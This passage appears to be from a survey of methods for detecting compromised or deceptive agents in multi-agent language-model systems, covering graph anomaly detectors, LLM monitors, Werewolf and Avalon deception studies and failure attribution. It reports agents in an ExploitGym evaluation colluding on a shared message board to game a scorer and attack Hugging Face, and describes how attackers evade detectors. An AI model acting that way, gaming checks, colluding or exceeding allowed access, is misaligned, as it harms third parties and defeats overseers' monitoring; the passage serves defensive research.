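$$s_i = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \text{sim}(z_i, z_j).$$

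An agent unlike the others has a low average similarity and therefore a high score. In most of the tests, BlindGuard flags the three agents with the highest scores and cuts their links.

### The minority looks guilty

Suppose five agents split into a pair and a trio. Any two agents in the same group have a similarity of 0.9, and any two in different groups have a similarity of 0.2. The sum in the formula includes each agent's similarity to itself, which is 1.

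| Agent | Itself | Rest of its group | Other group | Average similarity | Anomaly score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the pair | 1 | 1 × 0.9 | 3 × 0.2 | 2.5 / 5 = 0.50 | −0.50 |
| Each of the trio | 1 | 2 × 0.9 | 2 × 0.2 | 3.2 / 5 = 0.64 | −0.64 |

The pair has the higher anomaly scores, so a detector that flags two agents flags the pair. The calculation does not depend on who is honest. If the pair are attackers and the other three agents are honest, the detector is right about all five, but if the pair are honest and the other three are attackers, it silences the honest agents and leaves the attackers in control. Leaving out self-similarity would not help, because it adds the same amount to every agent's total.

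The larger group is safe only if its members are similar enough. Suppose the trio are honest agents who reach the same answer in different ways, so their similarity to one another is only 0.5. Their average drops to (1 + 2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.2) / 5 = 0.48, below the pair's 0.50, and they become the suspects even though they are the majority. Attackers who all received the same wrong answer and similar instructions might well resemble each other more than independent reasoners do.

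Miao and colleagues found errors of this kind when agents answered a question about the chance that a boy called Marcus will have to hand in his homework. BlindGuard flagged some honest agents that added their own assumptions or used an unusual format. It also missed some attackers that stayed on topic and added plausible caveats, such as that substitute teachers often still collect homework.

The contrastive training should reduce this problem by teaching the network to ignore ordinary differences between normal agents. To see how much it helps, Miao and colleagues applied the same score to the untrained embeddings. They measured detection by AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen attacker scores higher than a randomly chosen honest agent, so guessing gives 50%. Against prompt attacks on CSQA, training raised the AUC from 66% to 86% in stars and from 68%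 to 80% in chains, but lowered it slightly in random networks, from 78% to 75%. For memory attacks, training added only one to five points. Much of BlindGuard's performance therefore comes from the simple comparison with the group.

### Looking at single words

A detector that relies on an embedding of a whole response can miss a short malicious passage. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* with XG-Guard, which analyses each response both as a whole and token by token. Several of them had also worked on BlindGuard.

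XG-Guard averages the agents' vectors to get two themes for the conversation, one from whole responses and one from individual words. It scores each agent by its distance from both themes. The detector trains only on normal conversations, learning to place each agent clearly closer to the theme of its own conversation than to the theme of another.

The two scores are difficult to combine because suspicious words can pull the word-level theme towards the attackers, making honest agents look like the outliers. XG-Guard therefore multiplies the word-level score by its covariance with the whole-response score. If the two scores rank agents in opposite orders, the covariance is negative and reverses the word-level score. When Pan and colleagues averaged the two scores instead, the AUC for tool attacks in tree networks fell from 99.6% to 48.3%, slightly worse than guessing.

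The word scores also give operators an explanation they can check, by showing which words raised the score. In one example, XG-Guard highlighted "should be accepted as accurate", and in another "find the personal details". It sometimes also highlighted punctuation marks, because the embedding model mixes information from nearby words into them. An operator still has to decide whether the highlighted words are malicious.

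### From AUC to accusations

Miao et al. and Pan et al. both put exactly three attackers in every test conversation and had each detector flag exactly three agents, so every missed attacker means one honest agent was wrongly flagged. Nearly all their AUC figures are multiples of 1/225, which is consistent with calculating AUC from the flags themselves over 60 conversations, each with three attackers and five honest agents. If so, the number of missed attackers can be calculated from the AUC.

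The table gives these reconstructed counts for chains of GPT-4o-mini agents in Pan and colleagues' experiments. Each number counts both the attackers missed, out of 180, and the honest agents wrongly accused, out of 300. Flagging three agents at random would miss about 112 attackers.

| Attack | G-Safeguard | BlindGuard | XG-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, CSQA | 0 | 50 | 29 |
| Prompts, MMLU | 4 | 36 | 11 |
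| Prompts, GSM8K | 2 | 78 | 5 |
| Tools | 0 | 34 | 1 |
| Memory, PoisonRAG | 0 | 43 | 1 |
| Memory, CSQA | 9 | 65 | 21 |

BlindGuard was weakest on the mathematics problems in GSM8K. A wrong solution can differ from a right one in only a few words or numbers, so the embedding of the whole response may barely change. XG-Guard did much better on these problems, which suggests that those small differences matter for detection. Across the four kinds of network, its AUC ranged from 87% to nearly 100%, though Pan and colleagues write that it exceeded 90% everywhere.

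Both teams treat G-Safeguard as an upper bound because it was trained on labelled attacks. Its advantage disappears if it was trained on a different kind of attack from the one it faces. When Miao and colleagues trained it on prompt attacks and tested it on memory attacks, its AUC was 60% to 64%, compared with 94% to 96% when it was trained on memory attacks. In chains, it missed about 91 of 180 attackers instead of 12. BlindGuard, which was trained without attacks, missed about 60. The supervised detector is the better choice if the operator can predict the attack. Otherwise, the anomaly detector is probably better, even though it flags many honest agents.

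### Cutting links can work without finding the attacker

A fall in attack success doesn't prove that the detector flagged the right agents. Miao and colleagues describe a star network in which BlindGuard wrongly flagged the honest agent at the centre. An attacker at the edge had already sent that agent the wrong answer, but the defence still worked because BlindGuard had cut the centre's links, which stopped the answer from spreading.

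In many published results, how well a method detects harmful agents does not match how well it protects the system. DOMINANT, in the first row below, is a general-purpose graph anomaly detector from 2019. The first three rows come from Miao and colleagues and the last two from Pan and colleagues.

| Test | Detector | AUC | Attack success without defence | Attack success with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
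| Chain, CSQA prompts | DOMINANT | 47.1% | 42.3% | 30.3% |
| Chain, MMLU prompts | BlindGuard | 85.8% | 38.3% | 19.3% |
| Chain, MMLU prompts | G-Safeguard | 99.1% | 38.3% | 19.3% |
| Random, CSQA prompts | BlindGuard | 75.1% | 38.0% | 25.0% |
| Random, CSQA prompts | XG-Guard | 90.7% | 38.0% | 25.0% |

DOMINANT was slightly worse than guessing at finding attackers, yet it prevented more than a quarter of the harm. Silencing any three of the eight agents leaves fewer paths for a wrong answer to spread. Better detection also stops lowering the attack success rate at some point, because that rate includes mistakes that some honest agents make without an attacker's influence.

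The rate can also vary widely between experiments that look the same. For memory attacks on CSQA in chains, PREM, another general-purpose detector, reduced attack success from 26.7% to 15.7% in Miao and colleagues' tests. Pan and colleagues tested it with the same model and kind of attack, and it raised attack success from 21.3% to 42.0%.

A detector that always flags three agents will wrongly flag three in every conversation without an attacker. Miao and colleagues found that, in groups without attackers, accuracy on CSQA questions with BlindGuard stayed within two percentage points of the undefended figure. But these groups chose their final answer by majority vote, which can still work after losing a few redundant members. Removing agents might do more harm in a team where each one has a different job.

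### Following the conversation over time

BlindGuard scores the agents in one round at a time. *GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, NeurIPS 2025) adds the history of the conversation. Its graph has a separate node for every agent in every round, with edges from each message to the agents that read it in the next round.

GUARDIAN learns to compress this graph and then rebuild it. One part of the network combines each agent's embedding with those of neighbouring agents, and another relates the current round to earlier ones. Two decoders then reconstruct the agents' embeddings and the links between agents. The decoders reconstruct frequent patterns well, so a large error marks an agent as unusual. GUARDIAN removes the agent with the highest anomaly score, updates itself on the remaining conversation and repeats the process in the next round.

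In one example, four agents had to work out how many of 35 marbles were red. Two gave the correct answer, 8, while the others answered 5.95 and 6. GUARDIAN removed the agent that had answered 5.95, which was malicious. A round later it removed the one that had answered 6, which was honest but mistaken. The last two agents agreed on 8. Only someone who already knew which agent was malicious could tell the two removals apart.

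Most of the tests used four agents, all connected to each other, with one attacked. Zhou and colleagues compared GUARDIAN with undefended debate, a version of debate that selects agents as it goes (DyLAN), and defences in which agents check each other's work. On mathematics problems with one malicious agent, GPT-3.5-turbo groups got 32.3% right in undefended debate, 43.6% with DyLAN and 52.2% with GUARDIAN. With GPT-4o, a stronger model, the figures were 45.2%, 70.3% and 72.1%, so GUARDIAN was only slightly better than DyLAN.

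A version of GUARDIAN that saw only the current round did almost as well as the full version. With a malicious agent present, the history added between 0.3 and 3.8 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the model and the questions. In tests where agents spread their own mistakes and nobody attacked, the history helped with four agents (56.2%, against 49.3% for the one-round version) but hurt with seven (45.5% against 53.2%). These results give only weak evidence that tracking change over time helps, though the idea is sensible.

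GUARDIAN's detection rate averaged above 80%. Zhou and colleagues also report its false discovery rate, the share of removed agents that were correct. With a malicious agent present, this ranged from 8.3% on mathematics to 22.2% on MMLU. It was higher, between 18.4% and 30.7%, when the attacker altered messages in transit, in which case there may be no malicious agent to find.

### Tracing where the harm began

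If a poisoned agent misleads a second agent, which misleads a third, all three may give the same wrong answer. A detector that silences all three stops the spread, but it also loses two agents that were working honestly. PropGuard tries to find the source and repair it. Yan and colleagues built it in several steps:

1. PropGuard makes a node for every agent in every round, as GUARDIAN does. A small graph network reads only the responses and gives each node a risk estimate.
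2. A language model called the inspector starts at the riskiest nodes. It reads their full records, including incoming messages, memory and tool results, and either adds a neighbouring node to the suspicious region or stops.
3. Another model checks every node in that region. It decides whether the node is harmful and whether the harm came from a message, a tool, memory or the agent itself.
4. PropGuard treats harmful nodes with no harmful predecessor in the region as sources. It repairs them, for instance by cleaning the memory, and reruns the agents that depended on them.

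PropGuard trains its inspector by reinforcement learning on staged attacks in which the true path of the harm is known. The reward rises with the overlap between the inspector's region and that path, and falls slightly with each extra node. PropGuard is therefore partly supervised, and it needs records of memory and tool results that an outside observer may not have. If the inspector never reaches the poisoned agent, PropGuard can also mistake a victim for the source, because the misled agent has no harmful predecessor in the region.

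Yan and colleagues use "compromised" more broadly than some other researchers. They interpret a lower attack success rate as meaning fewer compromised agents, and their check can mark an agent as harmful even if the harm came from a message it received. An honest agent that the attacker has manipulated therefore counts as compromised, so a count of compromised agents is a poor measure of how many agents were working against the group.

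They compared PropGuard with earlier defences in groups of GPT-4o-mini agents. The table shows attack success in random networks after three rounds.

| Attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | GUARDIAN | PropGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, CSQA | 44.7% | 27.3% | 31.0% | 18.3% |
| Prompts, MMLU | 44.3% | 18.7% | 23.0% | 12.3% |
| Prompts, MATH | 26.7% | 26.0% | 20.3% | 6.0% |
| Tools | 48.3% | 25.3% | 22.3% | 7.3% |
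| Memory | 45.7% | 18.3% | 17.7% | 7.7% |

In this 2026 comparison, a separate team found that G-Safeguard and GUARDIAN reduced most attacks, which partly confirms the earlier claims. However, G-Safeguard had almost no effect on MATH. Researchers without a competing detector still need to confirm PropGuard's lead.

Tracing seems to contribute more than repair. When Yan and colleagues replaced the inspector with a rule that picked the riskiest nodes, attack success rose from 7.3% to 24.0% for tools and from 7.7% to 27.3% for memory. When they kept the tracing but cut links instead of repairing sources, it rose only to 10.3% and 11.3%.

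Some of PropGuard's advantage may come from correcting agents' ordinary mistakes when it reruns them, rather than from countering attackers. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, about 19% of GPT-4o-mini agents gave bad answers on MMLU before any discussion, and PropGuard's 12.3% is below that.

### Detecting unusual actions

All these detectors depend on text. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, agents learn by trial and error to act together, and they may not exchange any text. An observer can still check whether an honest agent would be likely to take the same sequence of actions.

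The observer trains a model on honest runs to predict each agent's next action from the situation and the actions so far. During monitoring, each action adds $-\log_2 p$ to the agent's surprise score, where $p$ is the probability the model gave that action. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the model gives one agent's three moves in the line game probabilities of 60%, 60% and 50%, and those of the agent at 18 probabilities of 10%, 10% and 5%. Their scores are then 2.5 and 11.0.

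One surprising move is weak evidence against an agent, because even honest moves are hard to predict exactly, as Sun and colleagues found in the line game. The observer has to add up surprise over many moves and compare the total with what is usual for honest agents. A stubborn honest agent may still have a high total if the training runs contained few agents like it.

This method compares each agent with honest behaviour from earlier runs, so unlike BlindGuard's score, it doesn't automatically treat the majority as normal. Three saboteurs in a group of four can all look unusual. But the method fails if the task changes and honest agents face situations that weren't in the earlier runs. A saboteur that knows the model can also avoid detection by choosing only moves to which the model assigns a high probability, though that limits the damage it can do.

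### What the tests take for granted

BlindGuard and XG-Guard were tested with attackers in the minority and their number known in advance. If most agents in a group misbehaved, comparing each agent with the group would make the honest ones look anomalous. Knowing the number of attackers matters even when they are in the minority. When BlindGuard flagged two agents instead of three, attack success on MMLU in random networks rose from 26.7% to 34.0%. Miao and colleagues also tried a fixed cut-off on the anomaly score, which lets the number of flags vary. Against memory attacks on CSQA, the cut-off worked about as well as flagging a set number of agents in chains and trees, but attack success rose from 8.7% to 15.0% in random networks and from 9.3% to 15.7% in stars.

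The attacks also left traces in the text that an embedding can pick up, such as arguments for a wrong answer or requests for personal details. An agent that writes a normal progress report while deleting a file leaves no such trace, so monitors that read text without a graph would also have trouble detecting it.

Miao and colleagues tested two ways for attackers to hide. In one, attackers saw the correct answer and imitated its reasoning while arguing for a wrong one. BlindGuard's AUC stayed between 76% and 84%, about the same as before. In the other, one attacker wrote something irrelevant to draw attention away from its partners. BlindGuard held attack success in random networks to 17.6%, but the decoy also weakened the attack. Without any defence, its success rate was 30.8%, compared with 42.0% for the ordinary version. Neither test used an attacker that repeatedly queried the detector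 and adjusted its messages until they passed.

Finally, the detector receives a correct map of who can talk to whom. If agents also communicate through a shared file or an unofficial message board, the map is missing those links. A flagged agent could then still reach the others after its official links were cut, and any detector that relied on the map would compare agents with the wrong neighbours.

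## Can a language model spot a deceiver by reading the conversation?

Detectors that compare each agent with its group represent messages as vectors, which capture what a message is about better than whether it is true. A language model used as a reading monitor can judge the text itself. It receives a message or a whole transcript, usually with a description of the task and the rules, and returns a score, a flag or the name of a suspect.

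A language model's judgement depends heavily on what it can read besides the conversation. In the line game, for example, a monitor needs the log of positions to recognise that the agent at 18 made a false claim.

### Judging one message at a time

In *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems*, Gosmar and Dahl (2026) built a monitor that reads the messages of a team of trip-planning agents. One agent drafts the itinerary, another looks up routes and prices, and a third proposes bookings. They all post to a shared channel. The monitor, called a Sentinel, receives a copy of every message and sends alerts to a coordinator, which can quarantine an agent. Because the Sentinel only receives copies, it can't stop a message before the other agents have read it.

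The Sentinel has three components. Four text patterns catch familiar phrases, such as requests for sensitive files. A behavioural check looks for bursts of messages, repeated probing and unusual message lengths. A language model scores each message from 0 to 1 for the risk of each of five kinds of attack. The Sentinel flags a message if its score for prompt injection reaches 0.70 or any other score reaches 0.50.

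Gosmar and Dahl tested it on 1,000 messages, half of them attacks, that another language model had written to their guidelines. To make the benign half difficult, they included authorised data exports and messages that quoted attacks to discuss them. They ran the test with each of two small open language models, Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3 8B.

| Detector | Attacks caught, of 500 | Benign messages flagged, of 500 | F1 |
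|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns alone | 130 | 50 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 4 alone | 419 | 57 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 4 with both other components | 419 | 84 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3 alone | 217 | 11 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3 with both other components | 276 | 58 | 0.66 |

Gemma 4 had a false-positive rate of 11%, about the same as the text patterns, and caught more than three times as many attacks. The comparison somewhat favours Gemma 4, because most of the attacks rated medium or hard lacked the phrases the patterns match, and many of the benign messages contained them. Gemma 4's precision was 88%, but it would be much lower if attacks were rare.

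Most of the gap between Qwen3 and Gemma 4 came from the cut-offs. Gosmar and Dahl used half of the messages to choose lower cut-offs for Qwen3 and tested them on the other half. Qwen3's F1 rose from 0.56 to 0.80, while its false-positive rate rose only from 1.6% to 4.1%. It had recognised many of the attacks but given them lower scores than Gemma 4 did. An operator who swaps one model for another therefore needs to set the cut-offs again.

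Gemma 4 caught all 100 attempts to extract data, 47 of 50 misuses of tools, 44 of 50 identity attacks and 160 of 200 prompt injections. It did worst on hallucinations, catching 68 of 100. Most of the hallucinations were false or unsupported statements, which an honest agent can also produce, so a hallucination alert doesn't distinguish a manipulative agent from a mistaken one. The model also often mistook one kind of attack for another, and put only 8 of the 50 identity attacks in the right category. This matters if the coordinator revokes credentials when an identity is stolen but quarantines the agent after an injection.

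Single messages leave out most of what makes a manipulative agent hard to catch. The 1,000 messages came from 946 conversations, so almost none came with earlier messages from the same conversation. An agent that shifts the team's question a little at a time, like the ones Xie and colleagues planted, may never write a message that looks bad on its own.

Gosmar and Dahl ran the text patterns and the behavioural check, but not the language model, on another 100 conversations of 7 to 12 turns. The behavioural check caught 40 of the 50 hostile conversations. The ten it missed were all those in which the attack switched between senders, and the text patterns caught them. The behavioural check also flagged 25 of the 50 benign conversations, which were all those in which someone had a legitimate reason to repeat a question. Neither test included colluding agents.

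Even a correct flag on a message doesn't identify the attacker, since an honest agent may have passed on a planted instruction.

### Games with secret roles

To test whether a language model can spot a deceiver, researchers need conversations in which they already know who the deceiver is. Social games such as Werewolf provide such conversations because the rules assign some players to deceive the rest.

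In Agarwal, Rana and colleagues' *WOLF* (2025), eight language-model agents play Werewolf. Two are Werewolves, four are Villagers, one is the Seer and one is the Doctor. The Werewolves know each other's identity. Every night the Werewolves choose a victim, the Doctor chooses someone to protect, and the Seer learns one player's role. Every day the survivors debate and vote, and a majority can exile a player. The Villagers' side wins by removing both Werewolves. The Werewolves win once they make up at least half of the remaining players.

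The Werewolves won 70 of 100 games, the Villagers' side won 10, and 20 had no winner. But the Werewolves have a large built-in advantage. If the group exiled a random player every day, and the Seer and Doctor did nothing, the Werewolves would win about 77% of games and the Villagers' side 23%. That calculation ignores days without a majority and the Werewolves' own votes, but the win rate still isn't evidence that the Werewolves lied well. The debates don't seem to have helped the Villagers' side, unless many of the undecided games were going their way.

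Agarwal and colleagues also had every player rate how suspicious each statement was. After a statement, an observer's suspicion of the speaker changes according to

$$D_{t+1} = 0.7\, s + 0.3\, D_t,$$

where $D_t$ is the previous suspicion and $s$ is the rating of the new statement, both between 0 and 1. An observer who starts at 0.5 and rates a statement 0.9 moves to 0.78. If the speaker then makes two bland remarks, each rated 0.2, suspicion falls to 0.37 and then 0.25, lower than before the suspicious statement. A deceiver can therefore recover simply by saying something harmless.

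The results by role were discouraging.

| Role | Average suspicion | Observers who flagged its statements | Own statements the speaker called deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villager | 47.9% | 49.8% | 71% |
| Werewolf | 53.3% | 60.1% | 76% |
| Seer | 55.1% | 61.8% | 74% |
| Doctor | 60.8% | 60.5% | 69% |

Players suspected Werewolves more than Villagers, but they suspected the Seer and the Doctor even more. Both roles have honest reasons to hold back information. For example, a Seer who reveals what it knows becomes an obvious target. Average suspicion of the Seer was 57.2% before it revealed its findings and 48.5% afterwards. Suspicion of the Doctor was 62.1% when its protection had failed and 54.3% when it had worked. The players were reacting to secrecy and bad luck, which are poor signs of deception because they affect honest players too.

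The last column shows a problem with the labels. Agarwal and colleagues count a statement as deceptive if the speaker privately says it was, and Villagers said this about 71% of their own statements, although their prompt told them to be open. The labels evidently include ordinary hedging and omissions. Roles are also unreliable as labels. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026), a study of model-played Werewolf in Chinese, points out that a player's role doesn't establish whether a particular statement is true, and a Werewolf can make many true statements.

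Agarwal and colleagues report that when players called a statement deceptive, they were right 71% to 73% of the time. Whether that is good depends on what share of statements were deceptive. The share given with the results is 69.4%, and at that rate, flagging statements at random would have been right almost as often. Their summary gives a much lower share, 31% of the Werewolves' turns, and a total of 7,320 statements, while the results cover 324. At the reported average of 32.4 statements per game, 324 statements would come from ten games, not a hundred. These discrepancies make the 71% to 73% figure hard to interpret.

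### Evidence from actions

Avalon, another hidden-role game, gives observers better evidence because some actions let them deduce facts about players' roles. *AVCORP* (2026) uses a version with three good players and two evil ones. A few players go on each quest and secretly choose to pass or fail it. Good players always pass, while evil players may do either. The first side to win three quests wins the game.

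Two of the five players, A to E, are evil. There are ten possible evil pairs, so each player starts with a 40% chance of being evil. A and B go on a quest and it fails, so at least one of them must be evil, which rules out the three pairs drawn from C, D and E. Then A, C and D go on a quest that also fails, which rules out the pair B and E. Six pairs remain, and A belongs to four of them.

| Player | At the start | After A and B fail | After A, C and D fail |
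|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 57% | 67% |
| B | 40% | 57% | 50% |
| C | 40% | 29% | 33% |
| D | 40% | 29% | 33% |
| E | 40% | 29% | 17% |

This calculation treats the remaining pairs as equally likely and ignores everything the players say. *CSP4SDG* (2025) extends the idea by using a language model to extract votes and claims from the conversation as constraints on the possible roles. A separate procedure then deduces the roles from those constraints. But a successful quest doesn't show that the players on it are good, because evil players can let it succeed to protect their cover. A saboteur in a work team could likewise cooperate for a while to avoid suspicion.

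The players know more than an outside monitor. If A is good, A knows from the first failure that B is evil. B will probably accuse A in return, so a monitor that reads the transcript sees two players accusing each other. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) therefore measures how each accusation in Werewolf changes other players' beliefs about both the accuser and the accused.

People also find it hard to identify hidden roles. In Avalon, a good player called Merlin secretly knows who is evil, and if the good side wins the quests, the evil side gets one chance to identify Merlin. *InMind* (2025) recorded human games with six players, and 22 games reached this stage. The evil side identified Merlin in 41% of them. Randomly guessing among the four good players would succeed 25% of the time on average, and would match or beat 41% in about 7% of samples this small. These results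 are only a rough guide to how well people find deceivers, because the evil players were looking for a secretive ally of the good side, not a saboteur.

A direct comparison of human and model deception requires the same detector to read both sets of games. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) uses this design with Mafia, a game similar to Werewolf. GPT-4 Turbo reads transcripts with the giveaways removed and names the two players it believes are mafia. The paper treats lower accuracy as a sign of better deception. But this measures how hard the players are for GPT-4 Turbo to catch, and a human reader might rank them differently.

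It is still unclear whether models that deceive well also detect deception well. Agarwal and colleagues hypothesise that deception improves faster than detection as models develop. They cite earlier work on the game Hoodwinked, where GPT-4 lied convincingly as an impostor but models were poor at spotting lies. That suggests a model can be good at deceiving without being good at detecting deception. The Werewolves' 70% win rate adds little evidence, since random voting would have produced a similar rate. A better test would have several models each play both roles against the same opponents, then check whether the models that most often escaped detection also identified the most deceivers.

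### Which agent caused the failure, and at which step?

Failure attribution is closer to ordinary work. The judge reads the record of a team that failed its task and must name the agent responsible and the decisive step (a step is one agent's turn). *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 such failures. The paper's best method named the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%.

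Later methods did better, partly because they had better records. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents 220 failures along with everything each agent had received, whereas Who&When contains only what the agents wrote. The table shows the accuracy of a judge that could search the records as it worked.

| What the judge could use | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
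| Agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Full record | 66% | 30% |
| Full record, plus rerunning parts of the task | 67% | 33% |

These figures are for judges that were also given the correct answer to the task. For judges without the answer, accuracy with the full record fell to 59% for the agent and 26% for the step.

Naming the right step is harder than naming the right agent, partly because there are more steps than agents. In a team of four agents that takes 40 steps, a random guess has a 25% chance of naming the right agent and a 2.5% chance of naming the right step. Since one agent takes each step, a judge that finds the right step also finds the right agent, but it can name the right agent for the wrong reason.

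Identifying the step also depends on details that are easy to miss. In one failure, an agent announced that a book was ready to be put away, although an earlier step recorded that the book wasn't there. The announcement looks normal until the judge compares the two steps. An agent's general role in a failure is often clear from less information, which is why losing the agents' inputs lowered accuracy more for identifying the step than for identifying the agent.

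Even the definition of the decisive step involves a judgement about responsibility. Chen, Wang and colleagues define it as the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, lets it through, they blame the second agent, because the team could have recovered until then. This is sensible for debugging, but if the first agent invented the fact deliberately, an investigator who relied on the label could blame the careless checker and miss the saboteur.

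Human annotators agreed less on which step caused a failure than on which agent did (0.64 versus 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats this disagreement as inherent to the problem and allows several reasonable attributions for the same failure.

Newer models disagree as well. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) gave several judges 47 failed runs and 10 successful ones. GPT-5.5 and o3 agreed with each other more than any other pair of distinct models, yet they marked the same step in only 21 of the 57 runs. The GPT-6 judges reported a mistake in nearly every failed run, but also in 8 of the 10 successful runs. The paper also reran the agent from selected points. The agent's chance of success didn't drop at 9 of 12 steps that a model had blamed, or at 5 of 10 that a human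 had blamed.

### Planted errors and natural ones

Some researchers plant errors themselves to avoid relying on human opinion. For *Who&When Pro*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) replayed the start of a successful run, introduced an error at a chosen step and let the run continue. They kept only the runs that then failed, according to *ReCast* (2026), which uses the benchmark. This produced 12,326 failed runs for which they know which step caused the failure.

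A planted error can be easy to find for the wrong reasons. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined 311 runs of one of the benchmark's systems, an agent that plays a text game. They trained a simple classifier that scores each step by its words, without comparing it with other steps. The classifier found the planted error in all 311 runs, while GPT-4.1, which read the whole run, found it in 58.8%. The mistake may be obvious from the wording of the step, or the wording may carry traces of how the researchers planted the error. Xu and Gao couldn't tell which.

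In 310 of the 311 runs that Xu and Gao used to train judges, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the planted error. The trained judges scored between 99.7% and 100%, but they had learned to detect where the text stopped. When Xu and Gao filled in plausible reasoning after the error, the trained judges' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while untrained judges' scores fell by at most 9.

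A second benchmark, AFTraj, mixes 108 planted errors with 55 natural failures. A method has to raise its first alarm at the right turn.

| Method | Planted errors | Natural failures |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier that sees the words of one turn | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.9% | 54.5% |

The word classifier and GPT-4.1 both scored 50.3% over the whole set, but they succeeded on different failures. Some of this difference may come from the tasks, because every programming failure was planted, while most of the natural failures came from other kinds of work. Still, the result suggests that any detector trained on staged attacks, including supervised ones such as G-Safeguard, may have learned how the researchers stage an attack.

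Several agents can also be at fault at once. On a third benchmark, Aegis, Xu and Gao asked GPT-4.1 to name all the faulty agents in each of 600 conversations. It named exactly the right set in 20.7% of them. Blaming every agent got the set right in only 1.5%, yet its F1 score was 49.2%, close to GPT-4.1's 50.0%, because its high recall made up for the false accusations. An operator who plans to remove the agents a judge names should therefore ask for the exact-set figure as well as F1.

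### What each test takes as the truth

The three kinds of test answer different questions, because each has a different source for the correct answer.

| Test | Source of the correct answer | What this leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Single messages | The guideline used to write the message | Whether the sender is compromised |
| Hidden-role games | The role the game assigned to the player | Whether a particular statement is false |
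| Failure attribution | A human verdict, or the place where researchers planted an error | Whether the agent meant any harm |

The labels also differ in quality. A game's assigned roles are certain. Gosmar and Dahl's labels for whether a message is an attack are probably good, since two people who checked a sample of 100 messages agreed with 98 and 99 of the labels. Human judgments about who is to blame for a failure are the least reliable. Chen, Wang and colleagues judge that in at least 21% of the cases in Who&When, the record doesn't contain enough information to assign blame reliably.

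Hidden-role games come closest to the problem of finding a planted insider, but their players know from the start that a fixed number of them are deceivers. Someone monitoring a work team doesn't know whether it has any, and agents on such a team sometimes report one another even though they aren't playing a game. The games also give every side a reason to be secretive. An honest agent on a work team usually has little to hide from its colleagues, so unexplained secrecy might be a better cue there than it was in Werewolf, though nobody has shown this.

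Failure attribution uses realistic tasks, but the judge starts from a known failure. An agent that completes its task while copying customer data to an outsider leaves no failure to investigate. Agents can also hide the purpose of their messages. Yang and colleagues describe two compromised agents coordinating through a message that follows the protocol and looks harmless to other readers.

The most transferable lesson from these tests is to give a monitor evidence to check agents' messages against. In Avalon, this was the result of a quest. In a company, it might be a tool log that contradicts a progress report, or the input an agent received just before it acted. A monitor that sees only the agents' outputs can't see the poisoned document that misled a confused deputy, so it may blame the deputy.

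## What happens when many agents break the rules together?

Most of the detectors described so far are built on the assumption that only a few agents in a group are bad. Two cases from the summer of 2026 don't fit that assumption. In one, hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the other, a way of cheating spread among 100 agents working on mathematics at Google DeepMind, while others in the group protested.

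### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models exploit security flaws. Each agent was meant to work alone and use only one specified flaw. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible to solve that way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to fool the scorer, and found they could leave each other notes in a software store they all used.

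In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what followed. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and posted over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

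The agents seem to have acted mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They expected it to check their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained the answer by the wrong route. OpenAI wasn't running any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting answers they had already worked out.

Nobody is known to have planted or tampered with these agents, so there was no compromised agent to find. They were breaking the rules to get high scores on their own tasks, and helping each other do it.

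### Sorting participants from the rest

The investigators first worked with about 285 transcripts, most of which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. This sample couldn't show what share of the agents took part, because it left out many that didn't, and it contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI later searched for every transcript that mentioned the board, which brought the total to about 1,300.

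Wijk and colleagues then had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read all the transcripts and mark each agent that attacked Hugging Face or did work clearly intended to support the attack. This produced the figure of 700. The definition is broad, so an agent that helped briefly counts the same as one that coordinated others for hours.

Whether the participants were a majority depends on which agents an observer compares them with.

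| Comparison group | Size | Share that took part |
|---|---|---|
| All agents launched | At least 20,000 | 3.5% or less |
| Agents that used the board | About 1,200 | About 58% |
| Agents on the board for at least four hours before the attack | 533 | Over 90% |

The first row is based on the assumptions that "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000 and that no agent outside the board took part. Some of the agents that used the board but stayed out of the attack had finished before it began, so not all of them were refusing. Wijk and colleagues describe only one agent that recognised the attack as malicious and decided to avoid it entirely.

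The name on a message didn't reliably show which agent wrote it, because agents chose their own names and nothing stopped one from using another's. One agent did so by accident on 13 July. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published cryptographic keys and signed 429 messages to prove who they were, though at least one reader seems to have trusted a signature without checking it. The investigators instead searched the transcripts for the action that posted each message. In a random sample of 100 messages, they found the exact action for 93 and a likely author for nearly all the others.

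### What the messages added

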